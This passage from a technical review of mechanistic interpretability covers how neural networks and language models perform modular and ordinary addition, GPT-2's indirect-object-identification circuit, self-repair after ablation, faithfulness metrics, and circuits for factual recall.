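A wave can supply this kind of partial information. With 66 numbers and a frequency of 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that is active near the wave's peak picks out numbers with particular remainders after division by six. With 67 numbers, the repetition is no longer exact, and the neuron picks out numbers that fall at nearby points in the wave's cycle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and the answer is where the sets overlap.

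Their mathematics also shows that a few frequencies are enough, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving the right answer a lead of a tenth of the maximum score over every other answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on clock and pizza transformers and on plain MLP networks, with one to four layers. In the MLP networks, they could replace every neuron with an idealised sum of waves and keep perfect accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed an additional kind of wave. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a related hypothesis that the variants all compute the same map from a pair of angles to a single angle and differ only in the intermediate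 steps.

A description that covers more networks has to leave out more about each one. For instance, the shared strategy does not predict that a pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on particular differences while a clock network will not. McCracken and colleagues also do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why a one-layer MLP network without trainable embeddings learns about n/2 frequencies while adding either a layer or trainable embeddings cuts this to a handful.

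*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing the method also does not explain why training finds it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly answers this for two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the starting values determine which frequency becomes dominant.

Modular multiplication shows that how interpretable a circuit looks can depend on the mathematics researchers use to describe it. Networks learn modular multiplication as well as they learn addition, but their weights seemed to contain every frequency, and earlier researchers concluded that the method was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the apparent disorder to the choice of waves, which suited addition but not multiplication. The network first replaces each number with its logarithm in modular arithmetic,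 which turns multiplication into addition. With modulus 7 and base 3, for example, 2 has the logarithm 2 (because 3² = 9, which leaves remainder 2) and 6 has the logarithm 3. Adding the logarithms gives 5, and 3⁵ leaves remainder 5, which is also the remainder of 2 × 6. When the researchers used waves over the logarithms, they needed only a few frequencies to describe the circuit, and it was a clock like the one for addition.

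### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with many other skills. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for arithmetic circuits in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with each number small enough to fit in one token. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of these MLP layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

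Each of these neurons seems to apply a rough rule. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others are active when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. No single rule is enough to answer 226 − 68, but several together can be. The rule for results between 150 and 180 supports 31 numbers. Of these, a hypothetical rule for results ending in 8 would support only 158, 168 and 178, and of those three, another hypothetical rule for results between 140 and 165 would support only 158, the right answer. The neurons apply such rules by each adding a little to some logits, rather than by eliminating candidates one after another, and the right answer gets the largest total.

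Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that assigned a neuron to a type of rule when the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts to which the rule should apply. By this criterion, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other prompts. The researchers also switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number chosen at random from the important neurons lowered it much less.

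These experiments show that the rules matter, but they are a much weaker description than the formula for the small network. A label indicates roughly when a neuron is active, but not how strongly. The faithfulness score covers only problems that the model answers correctly, so it doesn't show whether the account can predict mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and found that, on average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although they had expected too few to apply. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

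The rules also developed gradually, without a late cleanup like the one in the small network. Across saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found no sign of an earlier method. At earlier stages of training, the rules present at the end already accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' total contribution.

### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to trace how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. To interpret a transcoder feature in the graph, they measured its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for patterns.

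The graph has two main paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough by itself, since a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94 and a sum ending in 5 could be 45 or 85, but together they point to 95.

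The last-digit feature works like an entry in an addition table, and the model also uses it outside plain sums, including in tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model predicts that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature's description is accurate, because the swap had the effect one would expect from the description, even in an unfamiliar context.

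When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. So the model's explanation of its arithmetic is not a reliable guide to the circuit.

Lindsey and colleagues do not say what share of the model's additions the two paths explain. Across all subjects, they found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published cases as successes. They leave for future work how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

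### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models do use something like the clock. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. They fitted the residual stream at each number with a combination of nine functions:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

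The first function grows steadily with the number. The others place the number on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the shape a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is even.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they patched the fitted helix into the model in place of its real vector for a number. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the same vectors, made without assuming any shape, raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the fitted helix's success.

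The researchers then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Twenty of the 448 attention heads together produce 84% of the effect of all 448. When the researchers left only 1% of the neurons intact and fixed the rest at their averages, the model completed 80% of the prompts. When they also replaced the inputs to the intact neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons' real inputs.

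This account is missing its central step, which is how the model combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers do this by multiplying sines and cosines, as the clock does, but they could not isolate the computation. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

The description is also long, with about 124,000 fitted numbers for the 4,587 neurons. Each neuron's input formula needs 27 of them because the neuron can respond to a, b and a + b at all four periods. In the small networks, most neurons could be described by a single main frequency, so Yip and colleagues could replace a sum over neurons with one integral. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for GPT-J.

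### How far the accounts agree

The titles suggest a direct conflict, since one paper describes arithmetic without algorithms and the other describes a trigonometric algorithm. Much of the disagreement goes away when the four circles are applied to 36 + 59. Suppose that each circle contributes a cosine that peaks at the right answer, that all four have equal weight, and that the steadily growing part plays no role:

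| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 45 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The short periods separate 95 from 94 but not from 85 or 45, while the long period separates it from 85 and 45 but barely from 94. In the same way, one of the two paths in Claude computes the last digit and the other computes the rough size.

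Many of the rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues catalogued may come from neurons that are active only near the peak of a wave. If the wave has period 100, such a neuron would look like a rule for a range of results, and if it has period 10, like a rule for last digits. The neuron inputs in GPT-J do follow waves with these periods. On this reading, the helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the rules describe what single neurons do with them.

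Nikankin and colleagues hold that waves are only part of a wider mixture of features, and outside addition the evidence supports them. On integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary. It is also disputed whether language models add with an algorithm. The clock is an algorithm because one operation handles every pair of numbers. Nobody has yet isolated that operation in a language model, so the evidence fits a large collection of table entries, such as 6 + 9, about equally well. The table entries in Claude do not settle the question, because a transcoder trained to use few features at a time might split a smooth computation into separate entries.

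*Convergent Evolution* (2026), which trained models on addition from scratch, suggests that how a model adds depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. When an answer took up several tokens, the model had to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it developed circular representations. When the answer fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and the training procedure influenced which representation emerged. The three studies of language models used problems with short numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both warn that models which split numbers into single digits may add differently. A model with circular representations also does not necessarily use the circle that naturally fits a task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

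Other research has begun to connect these representations with the model's mistakes, which the catalogue of rules explained poorly. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows clean waves. Answers to sums of about ten digits are often off by one, and the paper describes a proposal by Wen and others that this happens when noise pushes an internal signal for the carried digit over the boundary between two values. If this is right, the mechanism of addition itself would explain these errors.

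Automated analysis may already be able to explain the broad outline of an addition circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a three-number addition circuit that other researchers had located in Llama-3-8B. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. Published work on the same circuit may have helped the agents, and they explained whole heads and layers, not the thousands of neurons that perform the unexplained part of the computation.

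## Choosing the right name: a GPT-2 circuit clear in outline and untidy in detail

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the sentence and Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. It is slightly harder than the copying that induction heads do, because the model must choose which of two names to copy. Choosing the name that has occurred only once is a simple rule that gives the right answer.

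In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, follows this rule. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the wrong one's. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

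### The circuit on one sentence

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, they do the following:

| Class of heads | Attend from | Attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | a mark that "went" follows "John" |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
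| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The nine heads in the first three classes detect the repetition. When the model reaches the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one. The induction heads get the same information in their usual two steps, using the mark that a previous-token head left on "went". Their output here points to the first "John", whereas in ordinary copying it would make "went" more likely as the next word.

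Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject) carry the pointer to the end of the sentence. They write to the stream at the final "to", where the three name movers form their queries. This makes the queries match "John" less well, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. They ran the model on one sentence but, along a single route from a head to a later part of the model, replaced the head's output with its output from a second sentence. The second sentence had the same wording except that it used three unrelated names, so it kept the grammar but lost the information about which name repeats. If the logit difference dropped, the route mattered.

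They also tested what information passes along these routes by patching in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from other sentences. When the repeated name first occurred in a different position in those sentences, the patch lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, with little information about which name it is.

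If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the outline of the circuit implies, it should have trouble when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the description of the circuit does not cover.

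The description also leaves out the MLP layers. GPT-2 still does the task well when any single MLP block after the first is ablated, but it fails completely when all of them are ablated together.

### Three scores for one circuit

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

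Completeness is a stricter requirement. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two performing alike. This held approximately for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that produced the largest difference between the circuit and the model found one with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference for the right name. The sets found this way usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

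The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each of the 26 heads, the researchers found a set of other heads whose removal left that head with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some effects were little more than 1%.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had 13 heads and left out the negative and backup heads, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better description. But it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because removing even random sets of heads revealed that it behaved differently from the full model.

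### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that fill in

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the right name. (The first number is the layer, counting from zero.) They attend to names just as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it makes mistakes.

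*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes head 10.7 more clearly by studying it on all kinds of text instead of one task. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head lowers that token's logit. This rule explains 76.9% of the head's impact. The head looked counterproductive in the name-task circuit because the right answer there is a name already in the context, so the head lowers its logit. Over text in general, this suppression improves the model's predictions because earlier layers copy too readily.

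The backup heads were a bigger surprise. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. The researchers picked the eight with the strongest effect. Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

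Wang and colleagues suggested that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for an athlete's sport, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time. When they replaced a middle layer, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit.

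Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less once that answer had lost support.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect with single heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They compared a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit with what happened to that logit when they replaced the head's output:

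self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct contribution)

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, though it rarely made up for the full loss. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

Part of the repair happens without any other component compensating for the missing head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing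 and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains up to about 30% of self-repair, though they regard this figure as rough.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally counteract a head's output and counteract it less when the head is removed. A few neurons often account for much of this effect on a given prompt, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

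Rushing and Nanda also doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of head. On ordinary text, backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start doing so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both observations fit the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer corrects errors that remain in the answer held in the residual stream. A backup head would then be a name mover that usually has nothing left to correct. However, Rushing and Nanda's impression is that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired in this way.

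All of this makes ablation a less reliable guide to what a part does. A head can contribute a lot in normal operation yet seem unimportant when researchers remove it. Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can mostly tolerate this because repair is incomplete and the important heads stand out by a wide margin, but researchers may misclassify heads near the threshold.

Parts of newer models often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how each layer's contribution aligns with that of the layer before it, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (A value of 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones.) When they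 changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the negative heads in the name circuit. It does suggest that circuits in newer models contain more parts that counteract each other.

### How the test changes the score

The 87% faithfulness score depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other ablation methods that seem just as reasonable. The scores ranged from below 0%, meaning that the circuit favored the wrong name, to above 100%, meaning that it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does.

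They varied three things about the test. Scores were much higher when they ablated particular connections between heads rather than whole heads. Scores were also higher when they replaced an activation with an average rather than with its value on one other sentence, and when they confined each head to the word positions where it is supposed to act rather than letting it act everywhere. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, and the test that most closely matches this description gave a median score well over 100%.

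The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging or the division comes first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences, then computed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. If the full model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit scores 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real data too, the second calculation gave substantially higher scores.

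It also showed that the circuit's scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were consistently higher when the subject's name came first ("When John and Mary...") than when it came second. The 87% is therefore partly the result of averaging sentences on which the circuit overshoots the full model with sentences on which it falls short.

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation helps define the task, and they do not conclude that one method is right. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever supplies it. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method, and scores from different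 studies are hard to compare.

### Several circuits for one task

Work from 2026 raises a more basic doubt about whether GPT-2 has one circuit for this task at all. The transfer tests by Rai and colleagues included seven variants of the name task, some with three people instead of two and some with single letters instead of names. The researchers compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one variant's circuit worked on the other variant, and in the seventh, neither did. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 3 of 21 pairs.

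All nine pairs did for completing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform. The comparison is slightly uneven, because changing the length of a repeated sequence alters the task less than adding a third person does. Still, it agrees with earlier evidence that the copying rule is the more stable of the two.

The circuit also varies from prompt to prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits fall into distinct clusters. The heads receive systematically different signals in each cluster, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. When the researchers gave the task in four languages, the models reused the same parts but often sent language-specific signals between them, so the mechanism can change even when the list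 of heads stays the same.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that handle the same sentences. They searched for a small set of connections that can do the task with every other connection set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier results. In GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, and they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Over 20 searches, the circuits had 11 connections in common.

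Backup heads take over after an ablation, but Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active in the intact model. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist, as the paper's most extreme example illustrates. A circuit of only three connections chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

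In the intact model, head 10.7 is one of the two negative heads and pushes against the right answer. It probably succeeds here because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. With nothing reaching its queries and keys, the head should attend about equally to every position and lower each name's logit once per occurrence, so it lowers "John" more than "Mary". If this is right, the three connections can solve the task by a method that plays little part in how GPT-2 normally solves it. Passing such a test shows that a set of connections is sufficient for the task, but not that the model uses them.

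The number of alternatives also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, edge pruning, with two goals. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the minimum rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the stricter goal merely adds connections unrelated to the task. The overlap figures are also compatible with another explanation, that the looser goal admits circuits that get the right answer for the wrong reasons.

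### Shared parts

Different tasks can appear to have the same circuit. The circuits that Li and Subramani built out of whole heads and MLP blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, mainly because they shared most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, which ranged from the name task to school science questions. Fourteen of these parts were MLP blocks and three were heads. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two picked out relevant words whatever the task was.

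When the circuits were made of single neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the search method. In the name task, however, removing the circuit's neurons left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because attention heads do most of the selecting, as Wang and colleagues' account would suggest.

Two circuits can share parts without sharing a mechanism. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits for several tasks and found that they often had many parts in common but few connections, typically 5% to 15% of those in either circuit. The overlap between two tasks also varies with the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the name task with a task about coloured objects. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2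 Large and none in the larger GPT-2 XL.

### Two heads trained on nothing else

The task itself does not require 26 heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a simplified version of it. Each input gave two names, repeated one of them, and ended with a separator. The model then had to give the name that had not been repeated. With six names, there were 60 possible sequences, and a model with one layer, two heads, no MLP and no normalisation got all of them right.

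One head attends equally to the first two names and copies both. The other attends to the repeated name and to the name that differs from it, and writes roughly the difference between them, with the right name positive and the wrong one negative. The model adds the two outputs:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name cancels out. The real heads only approximate this, because the second head also writes a little in the direction of the sum. A model with a single head fails because it copies both names about equally and gives each a probability of about 50%.

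Adhikari concludes that circuits in large models may be more complex than their tasks require because those models have to do many tasks at once. The comparison with the small model shows that the logic of the task doesn't make GPT-2's circuit untidy, but it can't show that the other tasks do, because the two models differ in too many ways. GPT-2 handles thousands of possible names in varied sentences, while the names in the small model's sequences are always in the same positions. The small model was also trained on all 60 sequences in every batch, which left no unseen sequences to test whether it had learned a general rule.

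The small model also could not develop some of the untidy features. It has only two heads and both are necessary, so neither can be a backup for the other. It also has no normalisation, so it cannot have self-repair that comes from rescaling.

Better evidence for Adhikari's explanation comes from GPT-2 itself, where head 10.7 opposes the right name because it does something useful on other text. The backup heads, which move names in other text, may be similar. Training a network of GPT-2's size and design on the name task alone would be a more direct test. If it still developed backup and negative heads, the other tasks could not be the reason for them.

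## Recalling facts: a circuit that resisted reverse-engineering

A model that chooses between "Mary" and "John" can copy the answer from the prompt. The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't contain the word "basketball", so a model that continues it correctly must have stored the connection in its weights during training. Researchers can say roughly which layers retrieve such a fact and how attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt, but they have not managed to explain how the weights turn the name into the fact.

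### From a name to an attribute

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The decisive states came from MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. As a check, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to make the model state a different fact. These edits worked best at the same token and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that those layers store the facts.

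The editing evidence is weaker than it looked. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) cites later studies in which a successful edit did not reliably show where the fact had been stored. An edit may add a "loud" new fact that drowns out the old one.

The general account of how models recall facts has held up better. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports that MLP layers first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last token of its name. Attention heads at the end of the prompt then extract the attribute needed to complete it. When the researchers replaced the enriched vector with a version from an early layer, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to 50%. The heads also help select the attribute. At extraction, the right attribute ranked about 1,000th on average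 among the tokens promoted by the subject's vector, but first in the attention layer's output.

Other models may rely on different components to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-based models, while Qwen-based models rely more on early attention layers.

### How several heads agree on one answer

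Chughtai and colleagues studied the extraction stage, mostly in Pythia-2.8B. On a prompt such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four mechanisms that each add something to the right answer's logit:

| Mechanism | Reads from | Raises |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "country of" | many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
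| Mixed heads | both | both groups |
| MLP layers at the last token | probably the relation | many countries |

Only "Italy" gets support from both the subject and the relation, so no single mechanism has to produce the answer by itself. For example, if the subject added 2 each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation added 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" would total 4 and the other two would total 2 each.

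A subject head extracts the same kind of attribute whatever the question, so on "Michael Jordan is from the country of" one of these heads still raises the logit for "basketball". The relation heads barely depend on the subject, and patching the most important ones did not lower performance on average. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its logit was among the ten highest. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

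The direction of the circuit may help explain why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Training strengthens the enrichment of A and the attention heads that read B from it, and neither helps a model recall A when given B.

### Reducing the problem to five layers

None of this explains how the attributes get into the name's vector. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron. They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They chose to study facts because they expected to find superposition there. A model always has more facts to learn, and it rarely needs facts about two people at the same token.

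Much of the circuit could be explained. Attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the surname's token. MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the combined names into a vector from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Later attention heads, mainly head 20 in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The Google DeepMind team tested these simplifications one after another. When they replaced the extraction stage with a readout built from that one head's weights, accuracy was 98%, compared with 100% for the full model on the selected athletes. They then also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy still reached 94% with enough MLP layers, and was 85% when they stopped at layer 6.

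For two-token names, the input to these layers is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. The remaining question was how five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, map that sum to one of three sports.

The sum makes the task harder than it sounds. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model should not conclude that anyone called Michael Duncan did. A linear readout L cannot keep these cases apart, because

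L(Michael + Jordan) + L(Tim + Duncan) = L(Michael + Duncan) + L(Tim + Jordan)

If each real player gets a basketball score of 1, the scores for the two invented names must also total 2. Some nonlinear step has to respond to the combination of names.

### One step or two?

The simplest candidate is a neuron that computes ReLU(is Michael + is Jordan − 1), which is 1 when both names are present and 0 otherwise. (Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.) One such neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret but would not use superposition. The Google DeepMind team therefore tested a denser version, in which each neuron responds to many names and each name activates its own combination of neurons. These neurons would act directly on the names and output all the facts the model has stored about the person.

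All three predictions of the hypothesis failed. One was that the five layers would not depend on one another, because every neuron would read the names directly. But cutting the connections between pairs of MLP layers lowered performance, especially when the connections started at layer 2. This result ruled out only the simplest version of the hypothesis, since layer 2 might be changing every name in some fixed way that later layers rely on.

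If the same neurons produced every fact about a person, each of them should matter for all those facts. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his sport, college and shirt number, and ablated neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact hardly correlated with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

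The last test asked whether the neurons that affect the answer most directly combine the names themselves. The team measured a neuron's response to the full name, subtracted its responses to names that share only one part, and added its response to names that share neither:

| What the neuron does | Michael Jordan | Another Michael | Another Jordan | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to both names together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
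| Adds up the two names | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to either name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

They then divided the excess that arose in the neuron's own activation function by the total excess. The median ratio was about 23%, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers.

The team's other hypothesis, hash and lookup, included such earlier steps. It proposed that the first few layers scramble every name, known or not, into a distinctive vector, and later layers match these vectors to sports. The scrambling would work like a hash function, which gives similar inputs unrelated outputs. The strict version also failed. Pure scrambling would hide the sport from a linear readout until the lookup began, but the readout improved fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for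 unknown ones, although a pure hash would treat them alike.

Some evidence supported this idea. The outputs of most of these MLP layers had lost 60% to 70% of the additive structure of the names. In the residual stream, the loss rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. So the layers do break up the sum, but this could be a side effect of some other computation.

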